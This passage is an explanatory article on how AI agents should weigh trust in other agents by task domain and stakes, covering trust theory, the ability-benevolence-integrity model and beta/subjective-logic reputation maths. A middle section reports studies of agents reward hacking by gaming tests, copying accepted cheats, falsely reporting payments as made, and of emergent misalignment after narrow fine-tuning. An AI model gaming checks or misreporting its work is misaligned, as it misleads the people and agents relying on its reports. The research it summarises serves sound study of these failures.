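# Trust between AI agents that depends on the domain and the stakes

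## What it means for one agent to trust another with a task

Trust between AI agents is the willingness of one agent to depend on another for a given kind of task in a given situation. For example, a partner agent might have succeeded in 9 of 10 coding tasks and 3 of 10 payment tasks. A platform that lists agents for hire combines the two records (12 successes in 20 attempts) and shows the partner as "60% reliable". That figure is too low for coding and too high for payments. An agent that relies on it may look elsewhere for help with code and may give the partner an invoice that it will probably get wrong. The 60% figure is accurate only for a customer who sends equal numbers of coding and payment tasks, and even that customer would do better to send only the coding tasks.

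Real agents show the same unevenness. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) compared 14 agents on AppWorld, a public benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. The agents differed in their language model and in their scaffold, the program around the model that organises its planning and actions. An agent running on GPT-4 Turbo was best at phone tasks, one on GPT-4o was best at Venmo payments, and another on GPT-4o with a different scaffold was best at Spotify tasks. Since the last two share a model, their different strengths suggest that specialisation comes partly from the scaffold. Xia and Wang still consider a single score exactly right for an agent that is equally good at everything, and on their data the gain from choosing agents by skill was real but small.

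### Agents that hand work to other agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model receives a goal, plans a step and calls a tool, such as a code runner or a bank's payment service. The tool's output goes back to the model, which plans the next step, often with a memory of earlier steps.

An agent with a large enough goal can hand parts of it to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes two arrangements. In one, an orchestrator agent splits up the job and assigns the pieces to sub-agents. In the other, agents of equal standing pass work among themselves. The paper also lists four options for an agent with a task: do it alone, give it to a sub-agent whose capabilities it fully knows, give it to an outside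 agent that has already earned its trust, or try an agent it has never worked with. The problem of trust is hardest in the last two cases, because the delegating agent cannot look inside the other agent and can rely only on its record, if it has one.

Agents depend on each other when they delegate tasks, take advice, and review each other's work. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) treat all of these as decisions about how far to rely on an imperfect partner. Accepting bad work spreads errors, but checking everything takes so much effort that there is no point in delegating.

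Dependence between agents can accumulate quickly in software development. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sketches a pipeline in which ChatGPT sets out the plan, Claude turns it into requirements, Claude Code designs the architecture, GitHub Copilot writes the code, Aider reviews it and SWE-agent tests and repairs it. The pipeline is an illustration, not an experiment, but working systems have similar structures. Each agent builds on the previous agent's output. A developer who approves the architecture and never rereads it still relies on Claude Code when using what Copilot later builds on it.

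### Three places, and then a fourth

"The orchestrator trusts the partner" is an incomplete statement because it leaves out what the partner is trusted to do. According to the entry *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust is usually analyzed as a three-place relation, "A trusts B to do X." A, the trustor, must decide whether to rely on B, the trustee. Some philosophers replace the single action X with a domain, and Jøsang's 2007 tutorial *Trust and Reputation Systems* refers to the scope of trust. *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) gives the example that one may trust a mechanic to fix a car but not to perform heart surgery.

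Once the task is specified, it can be true that the orchestrator trusts the partner to write code and false that it trusts the partner to pay invoices. The 60% score cannot represent that difference. The scope of trust also limits what one agent can learn from another's trust. In Jøsang's example, Alice trusts Bob as a babysitter, and Bob trusts Eric as a car mechanic. Alice cannot infer from this whether she should leave her child with Eric.

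Whether A trusts B to do X can also depend on the context, so Kearns (2023), in *Contextual Trust*, adds a fourth term and writes "A trusts B to do X in context C". Kearns describes lending a car to a friend who had learned to drive in a quiet suburb, and who then drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still lends the friend the car for solo trips around the neighbourhood, but goes along when the friend wants to practise in the city.

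Cerutti and colleagues describe a military analyst who depends on a sensor known to fail occasionally. The analyst then learns that most of those failures followed sandstorms, and that the sensor took its current reading just after one. The sensor's overall record is still accurate, but it is now a poor guide to whether this reading is correct.

Computer scientists who model trust in software agents often include the situation in their definition of trust. *From Manifesta to Krypta*, by Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, defines trust as a relation among the trustor, the trustee, the environment, the task and the trustor's goal. In the running example, these could be the orchestrator, the partner, a live bank account with no human review, the payment of one invoice, and getting the money to the supplier by Friday. The paper lists the goal separately from the task because an agent can carry out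 a task and still miss its purpose, as when the right sum arrives a week late.

Not everyone accepts context as a fourth place. Kearns considers describing the action more finely instead, so that "drive in the city" and "drive in the suburbs" become two actions. In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness*, Bauer (2014) keeps to three places because he sees context as a cause that raises or lowers trust, and thinks that including it would complicate a short definition for no gain.

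Bauer's position makes sense if trust is an estimate of how the trustee will behave, since an estimate can take context into account. It fits less well if trust is a willingness to depend, because willingness depends partly on how much harm a failure would do, and that can change while the trustee and the kind of task stay the same. The finer description of actions also makes record-keeping harder. If every difference in circumstances makes a new task, the partner's ten payment attempts could become ten tasks with one attempt each. Cerutti and colleagues note a related problem, that a trustor with a separate rating for every context has no rating to use in a new one.

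Another objection comes from the opposite direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, the philosopher Karen Jones thinks that even a three-place account of trust misses a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. That may well be right about people, but an orchestrator choosing a delegate always has some task to assign.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and reputation

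"Trust" has two meanings, which Jøsang calls reliability trust and decision trust. Reliability trust is the trustor's estimate of how likely the trustee is to do what the trustor needs. Decision trust is the trustor's willingness to depend on the trustee in a particular situation, even though the outcome may be bad.

The second of Jøsang's two senses of trust is willingness to depend on something, and an estimate of its reliability is one factor in that willingness. In Jøsang's example, a sensible person refuses to climb down a worn old rope from a third-floor window in a fire drill, but uses the same rope in a real fire when there is no other way out. The person's estimate of the rope's reliability has not changed, but the alternative has become much worse.

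The economist Oliver Williamson argued that in commercial dealings the word "trust" adds nothing to the concepts of reliability, utility and risk. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) agree that this would be true if trust were only a probability. They reply that the probability must come from beliefs about what the trustee can do, what it is willing to do and what conditions it will face.

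The same holds for the partner's seven failed payments. The orchestrator can fix the problem in a minute if an expired password caused them, but a new password would make things worse if the partner ignored the spending limit. Organizational psychologists sort such grounds into ability, benevolence and integrity. Williamson's challenge still has some force. For a decision about one payment, a good estimate and a good account of the costs may be all the trustor needs, and the richer beliefs are useful mainly when the trustor has to apply the estimate to a new situation.

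A trustee's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make relying on it a good choice, whether or not anyone does. Bauer defines trustworthiness as the actual probability that the trustee will behave as the trustor prefers, and trust as the trustor's estimate of that probability. Bauer's "trust" is Jøsang's reliability trust, but trustworthiness differs from trust in either sense of the word. A new payment agent that would succeed 99 times in 100 is trustworthy from its first day, even if nobody is willing to use it because it has no track record. Likewise, the partner is still skilled at code in a week when no one has any code to write.

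Reliance is the act of delegating a task or accepting an answer unchecked. It can happen without trust. According to Pranav V and colleagues, two well-known multi-agent frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, pass one agent's output to the next with little checking of its meaning. Each agent relies on its predecessor because an engineer connected them, and it may never have made a judgement about that predecessor. Trust without reliance is just as common. For example, an orchestrator may trust another agent to write code but have only invoices to pay.

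Most philosophers distinguish trust from reliance differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that trust, unlike reliance, leaves one open to betrayal. An alarm clock that fails can disappoint its owner but not betray them. The definitions that Jøsang and Tomašev and colleagues offer for software do not include this condition. They are closer to what the encyclopedia calls risk-assessment views, which some philosophers criticise for losing the difference between trust and reliance. For agents, the difference is instead between being willing to depend on another agent and actually depending on it.

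Reputation is what people or systems publicly record or say about an agent's past conduct. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a group's shared opinion, whereas trust involves an individual judgement. The two can conflict, as in Jøsang's example, "I trust you despite your bad reputation." Similarly, an orchestrator that has watched the partner complete nine coding jobs could trust it despite the platform's 60% figure.

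Reputation can also become a poor measure of trustworthiness. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Its record is then accurate but misleading to anyone with a hard task. An orchestrator can also rely on an agent that has no reputation, such as when it gives a newcomer a trivial task whose failure would waste only a few seconds.

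### A public history and a private threshold

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation from trust in their framework. They define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private, context-dependent threshold that the delegating agent sets. An agent with a high overall reputation can therefore still fall short of what a particular high-stakes task requires.

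Two orchestrators can read the same partner's coding record correctly, find 9 successes in 10, and still make different decisions. One accepts the partner because it needs a draft script that a person will read before running. The other refuses because it needs an unreviewed change to a live billing system. The success rate each requires depends on what it stands to lose, so a platform can publish a history for everyone but not a single judgment of trust. At most, it can keep the history in a form that suits different trustors. Tomašev and colleagues suggest doing this by replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a specific skill or context.

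Their wording is not quite consistent. Just before they call trust a threshold, they define it as the delegator's degree of belief that the other agent can carry out the task within its constraints and in line with its intent. A degree of belief is something one compares with a threshold. Falcone and colleagues separate the two in their model. The trustor forms a degree of trust from its beliefs about the trustee and the environment, and it trusts the agent with the task only if that degree exceeds a threshold, which varies with the value of the goal among other things. On this reading, history affects the degree of trust, and the situation helps to set the threshold.

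Castelfranchi and Falcone add that the degree of trust is continuous, while the decision to delegate is yes or no. In practice, the trustor can often adjust what it delegates. Tomašev and colleagues propose that little-trusted agents should work under caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight. Under these limits, an orchestrator unwilling to trust an agent with a whole account might still let it pay a five-dollar bill.

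### What kind of task, and what failure costs

Whether to rely on a partner depends partly on the task's domain and stakes. The domain is the class of tasks it belongs to, such as coding or payments, within which success is supposed to depend on the same competence. The stakes are what the trustor loses if the trustee fails, compared with what it would give up by choosing a safer alternative. The comparison is needed because, in cases like the rope, the danger of using it means little until one knows the alternatives. Three of the task characteristics that Tomašev and colleagues list bear directly on the stakes: how severe the consequences of failure are, whether they can be undone, and how hard the result is to check.

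The stakes can change while the domain stays fixed. Pranav V and colleagues consider a small patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, they will probably catch any error immediately. If the agent commits the same patch without review, a subtle error may stay hidden until the software fails in use. The patch requires the same competence in both cases, but the second requires stronger evidence of that competence before anyone relies on it.

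The domain can also change while the stakes stay fixed. A mistake in a short formatting script and a mistake in a small refund might each cost 20 dollars to fix. Going by its record, the partner will probably manage the script but probably fail at the refund.

Outside such constructed cases, the two tend to move together. A payment is often hard to reverse, while a draft of some code is easy to throw away. A trustor that hesitates over payments may therefore be reacting to the partner's record with them or to the money at risk. Tomašev and colleagues write of "high-stakes domains" such as healthcare. The size of a task can also affect both at once. Bauer imagines Peter lending John 20 euros, then asks what would change if the sum were 50,000 dollars. Peter would have far more to lose, and John would also be less likely to repay him. An experimenter who wants to know which of the two an agent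 responds to has to vary one and hold the other constant.

The first question is how a trustor should represent its trust. It should not count nine successes at coding as evidence about payments unless there is reason to think the two are connected, and it should give ten attempts less weight than a thousand. The second question is how an evaluator can test whether an LLM agent places the right trust in the right partner. A good answer to the first question does not answer the second. Chu and Huang observe that a reliable partner's work may still need checking when an error would be severe, and that checking an unreliable partner wastes money if no possible result would change what the trustor does next.

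## Ability, benevolence and integrity, and which of them depend on the domain

Seven failed payments are a good reason not to send the partner another invoice. They may also be a reason to distrust its code, depending on why the payments failed. If the partner misreads invoices, its code may still be as good as its record suggests. But if it reported payments it never made, someone should recheck the nine coding tasks it reported as finished.

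*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) presents a model of why one person at work trusts another, and the model separates these cases. The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, in the expectation that this person will do something important to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them.

### From three grounds to an act of reliance

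The model begins with three qualities that the trustor perceives in the trustee. Ability is the skills that let the trustee get things done in a specific domain. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to this particular trustor for reasons other than profit. Integrity means that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. A trustee who consistently puts profit above everything else has principles, but a trustor who rejects those principles will not see the trustee as having integrity.

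Mayer and colleagues argue that a lack of any one of the three can undermine trust, and illustrate this with an employee looking for a mentor. A mentor who knows the company well and is honest may still disclose a mistake the employee confesses, because the company benefits from knowing. A kind mentor with little ability may tell the wrong person about it and damage the employee's career.

In the model, trust also depends on the trustor's propensity to trust, a stable and general willingness to trust others. This propensity matters most when the trustor knows nothing about the trustee, but it can also affect how much weight the trustor gives to later information.

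These four inputs produce a level of trust, which the trustor compares with the perceived risk of the situation. Mayer and colleagues define perceived risk to include only the possible gains and losses that have nothing to do with the particular trustee. For a payment, these depend on its size and whether the bank can reverse it. If trust exceeds perceived risk, the trustor takes the risk, for example by handing over an important account. The comparison is qualitative, and the model has no common unit for trust and risk.

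The outcome then changes the trustor's view of the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity, which affects the next decision. The trustor needs to explain the result to make this update, so an orchestrator that records only "failed" skips this step. When an employee does a delegated task badly, for example, the manager may attribute it to a lack of ability, benevolence or integrity.

### Where the domain comes in

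Ability is the only one of the three whose definition mentions a domain. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who is excellent at technical analysis but has little talent or training in dealing with people. A manager may trust this employee with the analysis but not with a first call to an important customer. Mayer and colleagues conclude that trust is domain-specific and that an assessment of ability may not generalise to dissimilar tasks.

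Benevolence depends more on the relationship than on the task, so the argument does not extend directly to it. The mentor wants to help this employee, perhaps with everything, but may be indifferent to another employee. An agent's benevolence likewise depends on the customer. A partner that has served one orchestrator's interests in both code and payments might not do the same for another orchestrator whose owner competes with the partner's owner.

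Integrity seems to be the reason for trust most likely to hold across domains, since a principle such as "do not report work you have not done" applies to both code and invoices. But principles can also be limited in scope. For example, someone who keeps every confidence may still pad their expenses.

Mayer and colleagues also say that context affects how a trustor judges all three grounds. A manager whose decision contradicts earlier ones may seem to lack integrity until staff learn that a superior ordered it. They warn that strong controls can prevent trust from developing, because the trustor may attribute good behaviour to the controls. If the partner made its ten payments under a spending cap, its record of never overspending is weak evidence of what it would do without the cap.

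The model also predicts that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when the trustor can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the two sides deal with each other. An orchestrator working with the partner for the first time might find reports of whether it follows rules, but nothing about how it treats this orchestrator.

### How strongly each ground goes with trust

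*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) combined 132 independent samples of adults in work-like settings to measure how strongly ability, benevolence and integrity each correlate with trust. It corrected the correlations for unreliable measurement and estimated a weight for each ground while holding the others constant.

| Predictor of trust | Samples | People | Corrected correlation | Weight with the others held constant |
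|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 18 | 3,885 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Benevolence | 20 | 3,326 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Integrity | 35 | 7,284 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Propensity to trust | 10 | 1,514 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

All four weights were statistically significant, so each ground adds something that the others do not. Trust had a corrected correlation of 0.42 with risk-taking, such as delegating an important task or choosing not to monitor it.

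The weights are much smaller than the correlations because the three grounds overlap heavily, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.68 between them. Some of this overlap may be real, if skilled colleagues also tend to be fair. But Colquitt and colleagues suspect that people filling in questionnaires find the three hard to tell apart. If so, a trustor who has seen only good work may come to believe the worker is honest without any evidence of it.

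The importance of each ground for trust also seems to vary with the relationship and the job. Integrity had a correlation of 0.67 with trust in leaders but only 0.13 with trust in coworkers, though the coworker figure comes from just four samples. Ability seemed to matter more in manufacturing than in management, but that comparison is based on even fewer samples. Many of the underlying studies measured everything at once and from the same respondents, which can inflate correlations and leaves the direction of causation unclear. The analysis also uses people's overall views of a colleague and does not track whether those views change from one kind of task to another.

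### Why one dishonest act counts for so much

People seem to generalise differently from failures of competence than from failures of integrity. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, attribute this to how people weigh good and bad behaviour as evidence. Most people believe that only a skilled person can perform very well, but that anyone can sometimes perform badly. They therefore treat one excellent performance as strong evidence of skill, and one poor performance as weak evidence against it. For honesty, bad behaviour is the stronger evidence. People believe that a dishonest person will often behave honestly when it pays or when someone is watching, but that an honest person will never cheat. One theft is therefore enough for them to judge someone dishonest, even if that person behaves honestly afterwards.

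Kim and colleagues tested a consequence of this idea. They showed 200 business students a filmed job interview with an accountant, in which the recruiter mentioned an accusation that the applicant had understated a client's capital gains on a tax return in their last job. Some students heard that the applicant had not known the tax rules, and others that the applicant had filed the false return on purpose. The applicant then either apologised or denied responsibility.

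An apology generally worked better after the accusation of ignorance, and a denial worked better after the accusation of dishonesty. This interaction between reply and accusation was strongest for the applicant's perceived integrity (standardised coefficient 0.44) and weaker for willingness to hire (0.20) and the responsibilities students would assign (0.14). It was not significant for perceived competence or for a general measure of willingness to take a risk with the applicant.

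A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. The pattern remained but was weaker, with coefficients of 0.32 for perceived integrity, 0.19 for willingness to take a risk, 0.10 for hiring and 0.09 for responsibilities. Among applicants ruled guilty of dishonesty, those who had falsely denied it did almost as well on most measures as those who had apologised. Kim and colleagues call this irrational. It is also a reason for a trustor to be wary of letting a partner explain its own failures, since a language model can produce an apology or a denial equally easily.

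In a pilot study with 71 other students, an accusation of ignorance also lowered the applicant's perceived integrity, and an accusation of dishonesty also lowered perceived competence. The researchers suggest that this happened because they stopped the film right after the accusation, leaving viewers to wonder what else might come out. The result may also be another sign of the overlap that Colquitt and colleagues found.

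These experiments show how people judge character, but not whether those judgments are right. Kim and colleagues did not test whether someone who files one false return is likely to cheat elsewhere, which is the question that matters for an orchestrator.

### Competence and willingness

Castelfranchi and Falcone base trust in a software agent on only two qualities of the agent itself, competence and willingness. Competence corresponds closely to ability, and willingness covers much of what benevolence and integrity are meant to explain. Colquitt and colleagues similarly distinguish "can-do" from "will-do" grounds for trust.

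The two-part account suits a single decision. To get one invoice paid, the orchestrator needs a partner that can and will pay it, and the partner's reason for being willing hardly matters. The reason matters more when the orchestrator wants to predict what the partner will do in another domain. A partner that pays invoices because it earns a fee for each one may do nothing without a fee, whereas a partner that completes whatever it has agreed to do should also complete the coding task. Willingness to perform one action covers only that action, and Mayer and colleagues' further division helps to show which kinds of willingness might carry over to other domains.

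### Whether misconduct in language models crosses tasks

An agent's record makes it hard to tell skill from conduct. It shows a failure whether the agent confused two currencies when making a payment or only pretended to pay. Misconduct can even be recorded as success. A coding agent can pass its tests by writing a program that recognises them and returns the expected answers, a kind of cheating called reward hacking.

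Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether such cheating carries over from one task to the next. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and allowed the agent to stop and explain the problem. Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

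Vaid then gave agents a second problem, with no teammates' work to look at. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Those agents stayed in a single conversation, but when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

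Most of the carry-over therefore seems to depend on what remains in the agent's context (the text it is working from). All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, so the results do not show whether an agent that cheats on code would also fake a payment.

They do show how much conduct can depend on the situation. In one comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such message. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, saw the accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

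Research on training gives more support to the idea that misconduct can be general. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. When those examples show a narrow kind of bad behaviour, the model also behaves badly in unrelated settings. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may endorse extremist politics.

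The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about intent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The same conduct had very different consequences depending on whether it looked like wrongdoing, as with the tax return in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

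The same paper offers an explanation for the breadth. It identifies a small set of directions in the model's internal activity shared by four unrelated domains of bad training data. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been trained on bad data produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a related argument from earlier work, that it is easier to make a model misbehave in general than on only one task.

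Even so, misbehaviour spreads unevenly. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from one of the twelve combinations and tested it on all of them. Misbehaviour varied little with the topic and much more with the kind of request. A model trained to give bad medical advice would thus be more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a bad medical summary.

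If agents follow the same pattern, the boundaries for conduct will differ from those for skill. Knowing medicine is little help in finance, but an agent that habitually gives harmful advice in one could easily do so in the other. Good conduct spread even more readily in Askin and colleagues' tests, where fine-tuning on good answers from almost any combination brought misbehaviour close to zero everywhere.

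The effect also doesn't appear in every model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The misbehaviour appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it.

Few developers would deliberately train a model on harmful answers, so what triggers the effect in practice also matters. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes work at Anthropic in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks during ordinary reinforcement learning and then misbehaved elsewhere. Their team at the UK AI Security Institute partly reproduced the result. This result is the closest to the partner's case because the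 misconduct began with code.

Some of what looks like bad conduct may be lost skill. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites findings that a common way of scoring emergent misalignment does not separate it from a general loss of capability, and that different fine-tuned models go wrong in different ways. The benchmark it introduces therefore reports capability alongside eight kinds of misbehaviour and compares each harmful training set with a harmless one.

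In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers put a fault into a model and then looked for it elsewhere. An orchestrator has to reason in the other direction, from one bad act to its cause. Suppose its partner reported an unpaid invoice as paid. If training produced that behaviour, every copy of the model may share it, and the partner's code is worth checking again. If something in the conversation produced it, such as seeing another agent's cheating accepted, starting a new conversation may be enough to remove it. The human rule of treating anyone who steals once as a thief would be sensible in the first case but too harsh in the second.

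A simple count of successes and failures cannot support this kind of reasoning. The orchestrator would do better to count skill separately for each domain and keep one log of broken rules across all domains. Each log entry should include the model version, the instructions and the agent's context. Honest failures belong in the counts for their own domain, and how much they should affect trust in another domain depends on how closely the two skills are correlated.

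### Whether an agent can have integrity at all

Benevolence and integrity are human notions, and one may object that a language model has neither. Mayer and colleagues support this objection by limiting their definition of trust to trustees whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition. They write that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. On this view, an orchestrator that delegates to an LLM agent may also be taking a risk without trusting the agent.

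"An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" argues that trust requires more than predictability. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves.

One reply is to treat integrity and benevolence as predictions about conduct. Judging an agent's integrity then means predicting whether it will keep to the stated rules when breaking them would earn a better score and nobody is likely to notice. Judging its benevolence means predicting whose interests it will serve when its instructions leave room for choice. Neither prediction requires the agent to have motives or feelings. The example of the boss doesn't count against this reply either, because what matters is which behaviour the trustor predicts, and a prediction of harm is a reason not to rely on the agent.

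Vaid measured integrity in this sense by stating a rule, making it profitable to break and counting how often agents broke it. Skill can still distort the count, since an agent may follow the rule only because it cannot work out how to cheat. That probably does not explain why Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule, since it identified the faulty test and reported it.

A judgment of a person's integrity is useful across domains because the person who writes code on Monday has the same character and memories when paying the bills on Tuesday. An LLM agent may have the same name on both days but a different model, different instructions or an empty memory. Its record therefore predicts its conduct only to the extent that the agent doing the new work matches the one that earned the record.

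## Turning a track record into a degree of trust

An agent that succeeds in 9 of 10 coding tasks may have a true success rate above or below 90%. An agent whose true rate is 80% would produce this record about 27% of the time, and one whose true rate is 95% would produce it about 32% of the time. The orchestrator therefore needs an estimate of the agent's reliability at coding and a measure of how far off that estimate could be.

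### From counts to an expected reliability

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a way to get both from a count of successes and failures. They designed it for online markets such as eBay, and many later trust systems for software agents use it too.

In this model, the partner succeeds at each coding task with the same unknown probability p, whatever happened on the other tasks. Before seeing any results, the orchestrator treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior.

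Suppose the partner then succeeds r times and fails s times. For any given p, the probability of that run of results is pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. To update the prior by Bayes' theorem, the orchestrator multiplies it by this probability and rescales the result so that the total is 1. Since the prior is flat, the updated curve has the same shape as pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. This curve is the beta distribution Beta(r + 1, s + 1), and its mean is the partner's expected reliability:

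(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The coding record of 9 successes and 1 failure gives Beta(10, 2) and an expected reliability of 10/12, or 0.833. The payment record of 3 successes and 7 failures gives 4/12, or 0.333.

Both estimates are closer to one half than the raw rates of 0.9 and 0.3. The difference matters most for short records. An agent that succeeded at its only task gets 0.667 rather than 1, while an agent with 900 successes in 1,000 tasks gets 0.899.

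The width of the curve shows how far off the estimate could be. Under the model, the coding record gives a 95% probability that the true success rate is between 0.59 and 0.98, and an 11% probability that it is below 0.7.

A result can count as partly good and partly bad. Jøsang and Ismail let r and s take fractional values, so a payment that reaches the right supplier a day late could add 0.5 to each. They also suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that many trivial ones cannot dominate the rating.

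The assumption that tasks are independent may not hold for LLM agents. If the partner's ten coding tasks were small variations on one script, it may have solved the same problem ten times. The orchestrator then has less evidence than ten independent tasks would provide.

### The same average with different certainty

A partner that succeeds in one of two tasks and a partner that succeeds in 100 of 200 both have an expected reliability of exactly 0.5. Wang, Hang and Singh (2014) use this example in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* to show why a single probability is not enough to describe trust. After two tasks the partner could be excellent or terrible, but after 200 it is almost certainly mediocre, with a true success rate between about 0.43 and 0.57.

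An agent should treat the two records differently even though their averages are equal. One more success raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 in the short record but only to 0.502 in the long one, so trying the partner again is much more informative when the record is short.

Wang and Singh (2010), in *Evidence-Based Trust*, turn this difference into a number. With no evidence, the curve f(p) is flat at a height of 1. As evidence arrives, the curve rises above 1 near the likely values of p and falls below 1 elsewhere. They define certainty as the area of the curve that lies above the flat line:

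c = ½ ∫₀¹ |f(p) − 1| dp

The factor of ½ is there because the area above the line equals the gap below it, so adding the two counts the same difference twice. Certainty is 0 for an agent with no record and approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. One success in two gives a certainty of 0.19, and 100 in 200 gives 0.82.

Certainty in this sense is also lower when results are mixed, because a rate near one half is harder to estimate precisely than a rate near 0 or 1. With four results, Wang and Singh get a certainty of 0.54 if all four agree and 0.29 if they split evenly. The partner's coding and payment records both contain ten tasks, but the coding record has a certainty of 0.60 and the more mixed payment record has 0.48.

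Another approach is to replace the average with a cautious estimate. For high-stakes decisions, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, known as the Wilson lower bound. This gives 0.09 for one success in two attempts and 0.43 for 100 in 200. A cautious estimate is convenient for a yes-or-no rule, but it combines the estimate and its uncertainty in one number, so the orchestrator can't tell a poor agent from an unfamiliar one.

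### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic keeps the two apart. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001), developed it as a way of reasoning with probabilities that are themselves uncertain. Its basic unit is the opinion, which divides a total of 1 among three parts:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The orchestrator's opinion that the partner will succeed at a coding task is therefore (9/12, 1/12, 2/12), or (0.75, 0.083, 0.167).

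An opinion has a fourth component, the base rate, which is the probability the orchestrator would assign if it had no evidence about this agent. The expected reliability is belief plus the base rate times uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, the coding record gives 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.833, the same as the beta model. If agents on this platform usually complete 70% of coding tasks, the orchestrator can use 0.7 instead and get 0.867. The base rate has little effect on the estimate for an agent with a long record, but it determines the estimate for an agent with no record.

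| Record | Expected reliability | Wang and Singh's certainty | Opinion (belief, disbelief, uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tasks | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 success in 2 | 0.5 | 0.19 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) |
| 100 successes in 200 | 0.5 | 0.82 | (0.495, 0.495, 0.010) |
| Coding, 9 in 10 | 0.833 | 0.60 | (0.75, 0.083, 0.167) |
| Payments, 3 in 10 | 0.333 | 0.48 | (0.25, 0.583, 0.167) |

The first three rows have the same expected reliability, but an orchestrator should treat them differently because their opinions differ. The last two rows show where Wang and Singh disagree with Jøsang. In subjective logic, uncertainty depends only on the number of results, so it is 0.167 for both coding and payments. Wang and Singh object that this formula ignores conflict in the evidence and that Jøsang gave no mathematical justification for it.

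Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, justify this form with four requirements. Belief and disbelief must have the same ratio as successes and failures, and belief, disbelief and uncertainty must add up to 1. Uncertainty must be 1 with no evidence and approach 0 as evidence grows without limit. They conclude that the opinion must have the form above, except that another positive constant could replace the 2.

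That conclusion is too strong. Wang and Singh's own conversion, which multiplies the raw success rate by certainty to get belief, meets all four requirements and gives (0.54, 0.06, 0.40) for the coding record. The choice between them is partly about convenience, since Jøsang's version needs only simple arithmetic and an orchestrator can easily turn an opinion back into counts.

### Taking advice from a third party

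Suppose the orchestrator has never given the partner any code to write. Another agent, the adviser, has seen the partner's ten coding tasks and reports its opinion of the partner as (0.75, 0.083, 0.167). The orchestrator has checked eight of the adviser's earlier reports and found six accurate and two inaccurate, so its opinion of the adviser is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

Subjective logic discounts the report by multiplying its belief and disbelief by the orchestrator's belief in the adviser. Everything else becomes uncertainty:

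- belief = 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45
- disbelief = 0.6 × 0.083 = 0.05
- uncertainty = 1 − 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.50

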